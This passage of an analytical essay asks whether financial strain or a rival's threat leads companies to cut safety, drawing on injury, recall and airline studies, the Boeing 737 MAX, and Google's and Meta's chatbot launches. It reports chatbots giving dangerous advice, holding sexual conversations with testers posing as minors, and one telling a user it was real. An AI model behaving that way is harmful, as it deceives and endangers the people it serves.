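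| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated fall in injuries if cash flow rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of companies with large debts falling due | 11.9% |
| Oil-price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% |

A standard deviation here is large, almost 15% of a company's assets. The events were smaller than that. The tax holiday, for example, reduced injuries by only about 2.4% relative to similar workplaces.

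The tax holiday is probably the best of the three tests, because injury rates in the two groups had followed almost the same path beforehand. That was not true of the groups in the credit crisis test, and the oil test included only 19 producers. The tax result is also weaker in some tests that compare only workplaces in the same industry. Still, the three events mostly affected different companies, so it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all three. Injuries also responded more strongly at companies with more debt in the two events where Cohn and Wardlaw could check this.

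In 2003, Filer and Golbe had found the opposite, that American companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. A company at risk of failing may run its factories more carefully. But Cohn and Wardlaw object that Filer and Golbe used a small sample and didn't compare the same workplaces over time. They add that a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking any rule.

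That last objection doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because British research on violations agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw. *Debt-laden firms are more likely to risk work safety* (2020) describes a study of more than 4,000 manufacturers by Mark Pagell, Di Fan and colleagues. A 20% increase in debt was associated with a roughly equal increase in violations of health and safety rules. Profits and sales growth fell in the year after a violation. Fan takes this as a sign that neglecting safety hurts companies financially, but companies already in decline may have been more likely to commit violations.

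### Faulty products

Workers can ask for higher pay if they know that a factory is dangerous. Customers often can't judge a product's safety, so they resemble users of an AI system more than workers do. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that American companies with more debt, or a higher chance of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

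Poor management could cause both debts and defects, so Kini and colleagues used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries for reasons outside the companies' control. They still found a link between weak finances and recalls. They also found more recalls at companies that had more debt due when the financial crisis began, which matches the injury study's result for the same crisis.

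Yang, Li and Wu (2023), in *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, found that manufacturers with more debt had more product failures in the United States but fewer in China. They suggest this is because Chinese creditors have more trouble enforcing debts. An indebted Chinese company therefore has less to fear from default and can keep investing, including in better production, while an American company in the same position saves money to pay its lenders.

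Comparing China and the United States can't establish that debt enforcement makes the difference, because the countries also differ in how companies discover and report faults. The Chinese evidence is also mixed. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a 2015 study by Nie and Zhao in which Chinese coal-mining companies with more debt had more worker deaths. Still, the results for manufacturers suggest that debt isn't always a sign of danger.

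### Airlines

Airlines publish their accounts and can't easily hide a crash, so economists have studied them for decades. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate was about 7.4% lower the next year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would mean a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

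The link between profits and safety was only marginally significant in the basic estimate, but it became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average. It therefore doesn't seem to arise just because some managers are good at both making money and preventing accidents. The effect appeared mainly at the smaller airlines. The largest showed no clear effect, perhaps because they could raise money more easily or because regulators watched them more closely. The accident data were too sparse to confirm this difference, but data on less serious incidents showed it clearly.

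Other studies have less consistent results. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports that profitability doesn't cause accidents when the two are tested on their own. It finds some evidence of a link when the test also includes the load factor, the share of seats an airline fills.

Peter Madsen, a management professor at BYU, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and offered a reason for the disagreement. According to the university, accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target, which Madsen inferred from its recent performance. The chance of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. If this is right, a study that tests for a straight-line relationship could find that profit improves safety, harms it or makes no difference, depending on which airlines it includes.

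Madsen suggests that people take risks to reach a goal without realising it. His result resembles the earlier example in which cutting testing could save a company slightly short of a debt payment but not one far short. Regulators may also watch airlines in obvious trouble more closely. Either way, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most desperate companies are the most careless. However, most of the 915 accidents may not have been disasters, because the official definition is broad enough to include a baggage cart hitting a plane.

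Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, studied airlines' service rather than their accidents. Airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals, but service recovered once they were in bankruptcy. If service had declined simply because the owners had little to lose, it should have worsened in bankruptcy, when they had even less to lose. But bankruptcy also suspends many debt payments, leaving more money to run the airline, and gives courts and creditors more control. Late flights and mishandled bags aren't safety failures, and passengers notice them much sooner than they would notice poor maintenance.

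### Lack of cash, impatience or a gamble?

A company might cut safety because it can't pay for it, because its managers care too little about the future, or because its owners want to gamble while other people bear the losses. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Companies most likely to cut safety | Likely effect of a cash windfall on a solvent company |
|---|---|---|
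| Lack of cash | Those that can't easily borrow more | Safety improves |
| Impatience | Those close to a target or deadline | Little change, unless the money removes the pressure |
| Gambling | Those close to insolvency | Little change |

The evidence on injuries favours lack of cash as the explanation. Companies with profitable foreign subsidiaries became safer after the tax holiday, although most were presumably far from insolvency and had no reason to gamble. The Chinese results also count against gambling. Owners can more easily leave creditors with the losses where debts can't be enforced, so gambling should have led to more product failures among indebted manufacturers there, but Yang and colleagues found fewer.

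Insolvent companies may still gamble with safety. Cohn and Wardlaw describe a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues that found some evidence linking debt to airline accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Shavell's judgment-proof problem would also produce this pattern, since an insolvent airline can't pay its victims.

Short-term thinking is harder to separate from a lack of cash, because a company that is short of cash has good reason to focus on its immediate bills. Pagell and colleagues blame managers' short-term focus for the British safety breaches, and Madsen's result fits that explanation better than a shortage of money. Rose's data couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

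The best-supported explanation for spending less on safety, a shortage of money, doesn't apply to rich incumbents, even when they are threatened. Google can lose customers to a rival and still pay for every safety test it wants. Its managers may be impatient or want to gamble to save the main business, but the studies of injuries and recalls provide much weaker evidence for those motives. An indebted publisher that adds a chatbot to its website fits the explanation better. It may skip a trial because of the cost, even if its owners don't want to take risks.

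A rich company can also leave one of its divisions short of money. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, which it linked to pressure to cut costs. BP was in no danger of running out of money, and neither was Boeing when it developed the 737 MAX. The budget and deadlines of an AI developer's testing team may therefore be a better guide to its safety risks than the company's bank balance.

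Results from factories also may not carry over well to software. The link between debt and injuries was stronger in industries with more physical equipment, where safety depends more on machines and maintenance, at 7.7% instead of 5.6%. Testing an AI model takes computing power, skilled staff and time, and more cash can't always buy more time.

### Harms that nobody has to count

Researchers could study injuries because American law requires covered employers to log any injury that leads to death, loss of consciousness, time off work, restricted duties or treatment beyond first aid. Most harms from AI have no equivalent record. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the company may never find out, and in most cases it has no duty to record the harm.

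Recalls are a less reliable measure of safety because companies have more control over what is recorded. A voluntary recall is a manager's own disclosure of bad news (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024). Xie (2021), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that vehicle manufacturers with debt about to fall due delayed their safety recalls, and the effect was large. Carrier Management (2022) describes research in which recalls were 77% more common during roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later. Products are unlikely to become that much safer as an executive settles in, so part of the difference probably comes from decisions about whether to announce a fault.

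These delays complicate the findings of Kini and colleagues. If indebted companies put off recalls, a count over a short period will miss some of their defects, and the link between debt and dangerous products may be stronger than it looks. But a delay also leaves more faulty products in use, which can make the eventual recall more severe than the original defect warranted. Recording when a company first learned of a defect would help. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for that date when a company announces a recall, and the average gap between the two is about 90 days for medical products. The regulator of ordinary consumer products doesn't collect the date.

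Rose found a similar problem with airline incidents, which airlines can leave unreported more easily than accidents. International flights had a higher accident rate than domestic ones but almost no reported incidents. Rose thinks missing reports explain at least part of this, and warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents than careless airlines do.

The same could happen with AI, because a company that spends less on monitoring will find fewer of its own failures. If one company has 100 harmful failures and detects 80, while another has 200 and detects 50, the second will look safer in any count that relies on companies' own reports.

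Companies also have less reason to prevent harm that is unlikely to be detected. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each workplace injury costs a company $99,000, mostly through higher wages, lost production and insurance. Companies short of cash had more injuries despite this cost, and an AI company may pay almost nothing for harm that nobody detects.

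## How do established companies react when a new technology threatens their main business?

Heavy debt or a shortage of cash usually wouldn't push a profitable company towards bigger risks, even if its main business is shrinking. Its managers may still take bigger risks because people tend to judge results against a target, and a company can miss its target badly while nowhere near bankruptcy.

### Missing a target

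Researchers call this target an aspiration level, the result that managers treat as the line between success and failure. Managers may base it on the company's own past results or on its rivals' results. The organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March argued in 1963 that companies look for new ways of doing things when results fall below this level and mostly stop looking when results are above it.

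Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is another reason to expect risk-taking. In one of their experiments, 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. When the same amounts were gains, 80% preferred the sure 3,000.

Suppose a manager can choose between a certain return of 7% and a gamble with an equal chance of returning 10% or 3%. The gamble has the lower average, 6.5%. Suppose also that each extra point above or below the manager's target matters a little less than the one before, so a return n points above the target scores √n and a return n points below it scores −√n. The table gives the average score for each choice.

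| | Certain return | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Target of 10% | −1.73 | −1.32 |
| Target of 5% | 1.41 | 0.41 |

The manager with the higher target chooses the risky option and the other chooses the safe one, although both have the same options and neither company has any debt. Kacperczyk (2015) warns that prospect theory is about individuals, while Cyert and March's theory is about organisations. A company's decisions pass through committees and budgets, so it may not respond to disappointing results as an individual would.

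March and another researcher, Zur Shapira, later suggested that managers sometimes focus on the point at which the company would fail, rather than on the target. When results are bad, managers who are focused on the target take risks to reach it, while those focused on survival become cautious because they see the company getting closer to failure.

Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, tested this idea using data on 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995. They expected managers of large companies to focus on the target, because a large company can survive many bad years, and managers of small companies to focus on the survival point. They measured risk by factory expansion, because shipbuilding machinery is hard to resell and demand for ships fluctuates widely.

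The results mostly fit. The estimates imply that when return on equity fell 10 percentage points further below its usual level, the smallest company, with 538 employees, would have about 7% less machinery a year later, while the largest, Mitsubishi, with 78,104 employees, would have about 31% more. The effect switched from a decrease to an increase at roughly 1,600 employees. On a broader measure of expansion, the largest companies' reaction was less consistent, and in one version it could have been due to chance. Audia and Greve controlled for cash flow, so a shortage of money doesn't easily explain why the small companies held back.

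The study covers only eleven companies in one industry, and building a new dry dock mainly risks the company's own money. But the companies are large and solvent, which is unusual for such a study and true of most AI incumbents, so the results give some reason to expect AI incumbents to take more business risk when their performance disappoints.

Two details make the shipbuilding evidence harder to apply to AI. The shipbuilders reacted to their own past results but did not react significantly to doing worse than other shipbuilders, which is the comparison that matters in models of laggards in a race. Their targets also adjusted quickly. In the best-fitting formula for return on equity, the latest result had a weight of 90% and the old target 10%, so a company that slipped from 20% to 10% would soon aim for 11%. If returns fell by one point a year, the company would never be much more than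 a point below its target. A sudden threat should therefore lead to more risk-taking than a long decline, unless managers react to losses they expect.

Across many industries, companies react only slightly, on average, when their results fall below target. *Unfinished business* (2023) combined 205 studies with almost 3.4 million yearly observations of companies. Companies responded more as results fell further below target, but the correlation was only −0.076, so the shortfall accounts for less than 1% of the variation in what companies did. The responses also included research spending and changes of strategy, which aren't always risky. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2018), an earlier meta-analysis of 154 studies, found stronger evidence that companies below target search for solutions than that they change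 what they do.

A small average effect could hide opposite reactions, as it did among the shipbuilders. Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies showing that results below target affected companies' risk-taking. Four pointed to more risk-taking and two to less.

How close a company is to its target may also matter. *Missed It By 'That Much'* (2026) draws on gambling research to argue that managers who narrowly miss a target become frustrated and take risks out of proportion to the gap. That would fit Madsen's finding that US airlines had the most accidents when profits were close to target. According to BYU, the pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents.

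INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes another airline study, in which Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve directly measured a safety decision by airlines worldwide. After an accident that destroyed an aircraft, airlines often sell some of their planes and replace them with models they consider more reliable. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, the less profitable ones increased aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, and the more profitable ones by 29%. The less profitable airlines also reacted more strongly to bad press.

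Gaba and Greve's explanation is that weak airlines fear they wouldn't survive another scandal. So pressure can make managers more careful about a danger when they think it could destroy the company. But Gaba and Greve accept that safety tends to decline when an airline's margins are low, and suggest that senior managers may replace aircraft partly to make up for cost-cutting elsewhere. These airlines were also reacting to a crash that everyone knew about. Managers facing a danger that hasn't yet hurt anybody have less reason to react this way.

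### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that organisations become less flexible under threat. They take in less information through fewer channels, senior people make more of the decisions, and everyone falls back on what they know best. A threat here is something people expect to harm their vital interests, and Amabile and Conti (1999) point out that this covers most organisations that are laying off staff.

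Rigidity makes a company cautious only if its familiar routines are cautious. A threat should push a company that usually launches quickly and fixes problems afterwards to do more of that, and one that usually tests for a year to keep doing so.

Staw and colleagues based the theory on existing research, much of it about individuals under stress, and collected no new data. Later support includes Asija and Ringov's *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, which used a natural experiment and found that companies afraid of losing knowledge could become more rigid in their research. But more than forty years after the theory appeared, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that it was still unclear which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions.

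### Newspapers and the internet

A company can react to a threat with both risk-taking and rigidity. Gilbert (2005) reached this conclusion in *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* by studying how eight American newspaper organisations responded to digital publishing. He distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to move money into the new technology, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how the company works once it has invested the money.

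Newspaper executives spent little on the internet while they saw it as a modest opportunity. They spent more once they feared it would take their readers and classified advertising. But the same fear led senior managers to take control of the digital ventures, experiment less and rely on what the newspaper already had. They spent heavily on websites that were largely copies of the printed paper.

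A survey described in Nieman Reports suggests that newspapers commonly copied print content onto their websites. About half of the 100 largest papers took more than three quarters of their website's content from print. In autumn 2000, 54% of the online managers at 100 leading newspapers called the internet a powerful or extremely powerful threat. These figures don't show that the papers whose managers saw a threat were the ones that copied.

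Some of the newspapers Gilbert studied avoided the problem by setting up a separate unit for the internet. The unit's staff could treat it as an opportunity, while the parent company kept funding them out of fear.

A later replication only partly confirmed this account. König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, studied book retailers and telecommunications companies. They found that fear of loss led to investment only when managers felt moderately in control of events. Managers who felt little control could withhold investment, and their routines became even more rigid. Managers who expected to gain from the new technology and felt strongly in control also invested. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* notes that this contradicts Gilbert. An incumbent's spending on AI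 therefore doesn't prove that it feels threatened.

### What would happen to safety review

The findings of Gilbert and of König and colleagues suggest how a rich company could become less careful without deciding to, though neither studied safety. Suppose a company has 3,000 hours of reviewers' time a year and launches ten AI products, so each gets 300 hours. If fear of a rival triples the number of launches and the review team stays the same, each product gets only 100 hours.

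The reviewers may also keep looking for the wrong things. A publisher's editors know how to check an article for errors and libel before it appears. A chatbot on the publisher's website writes each answer when a reader asks for it, so even careful editors can't check it first. Centralised control makes this problem harder to correct. When senior managers take over a launch, the people who understand the new system are further from the decision and have fewer ways to raise warnings.

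Gilbert's solution of setting up a separate unit avoids the parent company's habits, but some of those habits may be good safety procedures. For example, a hospital group that moves its AI work into an independent start-up may get a better product but lose the doctors who would have noticed if it was dangerous.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is probably the best-documented case of a profitable company letting safety slip while responding to a rival. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. The A320neo competed directly with the 737, Boeing's best-selling aircraft. Boeing had been considering a new design, which would have taken longer to build.

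In July 2011, American Airlines ordered 260 Airbus jets after years of buying only from Boeing. It also agreed to take 100 of Boeing's 737s with new engines, a version the company hadn't yet decided to make. Boeing's board approved that version, the MAX, the following month. Boeing earned about $4 billion that year.

Updating the 737 was also attractive because existing 737 pilots might need only a short computer course to fly the updated version. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. Southwest first ordered 150 aircraft, so that requirement would have cost Boeing at least $150 million from one customer.

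The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first intended MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, after test flights, it extended the software to low speeds and made it much stronger.

| | Original MCAS | Extended MCAS |
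|---|---|---|
| Speeds | High | High and low |
| Trigger at low speed | None | Angle of the wing to the airflow |
| Largest tail movement each time | 0.6° | 2.5° |

MCAS took the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down repeatedly.

The majority staff of the US House transportation committee, in their final report on the aircraft (2020), described several things Boeing knew that regulators or pilots did not. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots responding within about four seconds. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed the risk that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and training, and decided to describe it outside the company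 as an addition to an existing system.

In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. The group that decided on training, which believed that MCAS worked only at high speed, didn't require simulator sessions. Most pilots had never heard of the system when the aircraft entered service in 2017.

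On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. In both crashes, a false sensor reading had set off MCAS.

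### What the investigators blamed

Official investigators agreed that MCAS contributed to the crashes, but not on all the other causes. Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the missing information in the manual, as well as a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopia's report concentrated on MCAS, and the US National Transportation Safety Board objected that it paid too little attention to what the crew did. The board had earlier found that Boeing tested pilots' reactions to a false MCAS activation without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

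The House staff described pressure from Airbus as one of the main factors. They detailed Boeing's efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule, and cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf reported possible undue pressure. The report came from the committee's Democratic majority, and the Republicans did not endorse it. An expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical of the certification process, concluding in 2020 that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer.

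In 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. The department said the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. It also said other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the stronger MCAS. A jury later acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud.

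Parts of this history resemble what Gilbert saw at the newspapers. The threat from Airbus led Boeing to commit billions of dollars to a new product, which it then treated as a familiar one. Engineers relied on old assumptions about how 737 pilots would behave, and the company described a powerful new function as an extension of an old one. Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Gambling for resurrection fits this history much less well, because Boeing had a great deal to lose and lost about $20 billion.

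The Boeing case shows that companies can cut corners on safety without being desperate. Boeing's documents also support a plausible account of how a rival's launch led to a dangerous product. Airbus made it harder for Boeing to keep its airline customers, so Boeing promised them cheap training, which gave employees a reason to play down MCAS. But Boeing would have had some reason to offer cheap training even without the A320neo. By the time Boeing strengthened MCAS in 2016, it had roughly 3,000 orders for the MAX, so the original threat had eased, although the promises and the schedule remained.

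People study the MAX because it crashed, and Congress doesn't investigate the threatened companies that tested their products properly. Airbus was also racing to sell a re-engined jet, and it had no comparable disaster. Boeing's KC-46 tanker for the US Air Force had a version of MCAS that compared two sensors. The tanker programme ran late and lost Boeing billions of dollars, so commercial pressure alone can't explain why the MAX version relied on one sensor.

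## What did Google, Meta and Apple do when AI threatened them?

Google, Meta and Apple were all very profitable when generative AI began to threaten them, as Boeing was when Airbus announced the A320neo. Google released a chatbot that some of its own reviewers considered unready, and Meta gave teenagers access to companion chatbots despite warnings from its safety staff. Apple, however, postponed its most ambitious AI product.

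The companies mainly feared losing customers in the future. Google and Meta were not short of money for testing. Google's net advertising revenue was $214 billion in 2025 and Meta's was $196 billion, and forecasts quoted by Mediaweek put the 2026 figures at about $240 billion for Google and $243 billion for Meta.

### Google's code red

Google did much of the research behind modern chatbots but had not released one to the public when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers, describes Google as having been wary of the technology. One former employee said Google's engineers could hardly access its most advanced models and often tested ideas on other companies' models first.

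Google's caution had limits. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products. Google had forced out both leaders of its ethical AI team by February 2021, long before ChatGPT appeared. It also had a commercial reason to wait, since a chatbot's direct answer leaves less room for search advertisements.

In December 2022, Google's senior leaders declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and became more willing to take risks. According to employees, the leaders thought the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an experiment. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Products still needed 100% on child safety, but Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. This is unusually direct evidence that a company lowered a standard in response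 to a rival, although some other faults are more likely than bias to injure someone.

Google then asked employees to try its chatbot, Bard. One reported that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023, an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

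The next month, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team that found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google released it soon afterwards as an "experiment". Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. In the remarks Bloomberg quoted, she did not dispute that the reviewers had considered Bard unready. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

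Bard's launch was more restrained than one might expect from the internal messages. Google first offered the chatbot through a waiting list in the United States and Britain, and some employees thought it safer than competing chatbots. Google also had reason to fear mistakes, because a factual error in a Bard advertisement in February had helped wipe about $100 billion off the market value of its parent company, Alphabet.

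Even so, Bard is the best evidence in these three histories that a threat made a company less careful. The change came within weeks of a rival's launch, and employees described new instructions and lower thresholds, as well as a bad product. But many of them worked on ethics or had left the company, and may be more critical than their colleagues. Google also cut at least three people from its responsible AI team in January 2023, but it was laying off about 12,000 workers company-wide at the time, so those cuts are weak evidence that it had become less careful about safety.

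### AI Overviews and Gemini

Google took longer to add AI to its main product, search. In May 2023, it began letting volunteers test AI-written summaries. A year later, it released the feature, by then called AI Overviews, to everyone in the United States. Within days, users were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that month that the company had tested the feature extensively, including with a red team, but that testing could not match use by millions of people. She blamed some of the errors on satirical articles and jokes in online forums, and said many of the circulating screenshots were fake. Google made more than a dozen changes, such as showing fewer summaries for health questions, but kept the feature and later extended it to other countries.

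Google released AI Overviews after a year of voluntary testing, which is hard to call a rush. The scale of the release was a larger problem. Reid said that AI Overviews broke Google's content rules on fewer than one in 7 million different queries. At that rate, a billion different queries could produce about 140 violations, not counting wrong answers that broke no rule. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that AI Overviews had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. Experts told the newspaper that this was the opposite of the right advice and could make patients more likely to die.

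Google has also published safety information late. In 2023 and 2024, Google and other developers promised governments that they would report on the safety of their most capable models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models in the world, without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. It published a short card about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model before release and called the release "experimental", much the same label as it had used for Bard.

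When a company publishes its documentation late, outsiders can't check the testing while people are already using the model, though the testing itself may have been timely and thorough. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch in November 2025. By then, Google was a leader again, and the following month OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own. The better timing might mean that Google became more careful as the threat eased. But 60 British parliamentarians had publicly criticised the earlier delay, and the European Union had begun to require documentation for general-purpose models that August. Either could explain the change instead.

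### Meta's companion chatbots

Meta's business was in trouble in 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that its share price had fallen by 66% in about a year and that Facebook had lost daily users for the first time. Young people were spending their time on TikTok, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, admitted that he had missed the trend towards short videos. Fortune (2023) suggested that chatbots could help Meta compete with TikTok for people's attention.

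In September 2023, Meta launched an AI assistant and a set of chatbots with celebrity-based personalities. *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), a Financial Times article in The Irish Times, cites several people familiar with the matter who said Meta developed these characters as Zuckerberg noticed how popular Character.AI had become, particularly with younger users. Also in September 2023, US senator Edward Markey told Meta that it was releasing chatbots too early and asked whether it had studied their emotional effects on young users. Two years later, Markey (2025) wrote that the company had never answered that question.

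Meta seems to have designed its chatbots more cautiously at first. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, citing Reuters, reports that Zuckerberg told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after earlier versions had seemed "boring".

The most detailed evidence comes from the New Mexico attorney general's lawsuit against Meta. In January 2026, the state filed internal emails and messages from 2024. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes several of them.

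| Date | Who wrote it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Heads of child safety policy and global safety | Objections to letting adults create romantic characters under 18 |
| February 2024 | Unnamed employee | Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and adults' romances with under-18 characters |
| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than staff had proposed, and "racier" conversations for adults |
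| March 2024 | Two employees | Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and staff were building romantic chatbots that under-18s could use |

In another email, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that teenagers might come to use the companions mainly for sexual conversation. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted a backlash.

Meta denied the state's account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" documents and said that even those selected showed Zuckerberg ordering that younger users should not have explicit chatbots. None of the documents in the filing came from Zuckerberg. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) points out that an employee who claims the chief executive made a decision may be mistaken or lying. The messages are stronger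 evidence that Meta's safety staff asked for parental controls and were refused than of who refused them.

The refusal mattered because the chatbots' other safeguards were weak. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that in months of testing, both Meta's own assistant and user-created chatbots had sexually explicit conversations with testers posing as minors. According to TechSpot, Meta's safety staff had already warned in internal documents that the assistant would break its rules "within a few prompts", even with a user who claimed to be 13. Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but stopped accounts registered to minors from using its assistant for sexual role-play.

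That August, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The company said the passages were a mistake and removed them. So Meta did review the rules, but its reviewers approved behaviour that the company couldn't defend once the public learned of it.

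NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a professor and expert witness in the New Mexico case, cited Meta's own tests, in which its chatbots broke content rules up to 67% of the time. That figure is presumably for the worst category, so the average may have been much lower.

Adults could be harmed too. In March 2025, a New Jersey man with cognitive impairment died after a fall while travelling to meet a Meta chatbot. The chatbot had told him it was real and given him an address, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz recounts in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025).

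In January 2026, Meta stopped teenagers from using its AI characters until it had built a new version with parental controls, though they could still use the main assistant. Fortune (2026) attributes the decision to outside pressure, including a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into Meta and six other companies that began in September 2025. In April, Meta began showing parents the topics that their children discussed with AI inside its other apps, and in October it extended this to the separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Parents can see a week's topics but not the conversations. If the messages from March 2024 are accurate, parents waited about two years for controls that Meta's staff had requested.

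### What the New Mexico courts decided

In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had wilfully broken New Mexico's consumer protection laws and ordered it to pay $375 million. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report the jury's findings that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid evidence that its services exposed children to sexual exploitation. The case concerned Facebook and Instagram broadly, and the state sued in December 2023, before the decisions described in the messages, so the verdict should not be read as a judgment on the chatbots.

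In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to adopt new safeguards for children in New Mexico, including restrictions on AI chatbots. That brought the total to $942 million, roughly a day and a half of Meta's forecast advertising revenue for 2026. Meta said it would appeal. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion over claims that its social media platforms are addictive and dangerous to children, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). That is closer to a month's advertising revenue. But managers making decisions about chatbots in early 2024 would have had to guess at these penalties, which were more than two years away and mostly concerned other products.

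### Was Meta afraid of missing a market?

Zuckerberg reportedly said of Meta's chatbots, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," when speaking to employees, according to TechSpot's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The Journal's sources also said that Meta had relaxed the chatbots' restrictions under pressure from Zuckerberg, including by allowing explicit content in romantic role-play. The investigation, *Meta's Digital Companions Will Talk Sex With Users* (Horwitz, 2025), reports that staff in several departments worried that the "rush to popularize these bots" had crossed ethical lines.

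The remark explains Meta's hurry better than it explains any particular decision about teenagers. No published document shows a Meta manager rejecting parental controls because Character.AI or TikTok might get ahead. In the summary of the February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg's stated reasons were choice and opposition to censorship.

The timing also rules out desperation. Meta had recovered from its troubles by early 2024, and on 2 February its market value rose by about $197 billion, then the largest one-day gain by any company. The reported decisions about parental controls came within weeks of that gain. They fit a manager who remembers missing a market and measures the company against what it might have had.

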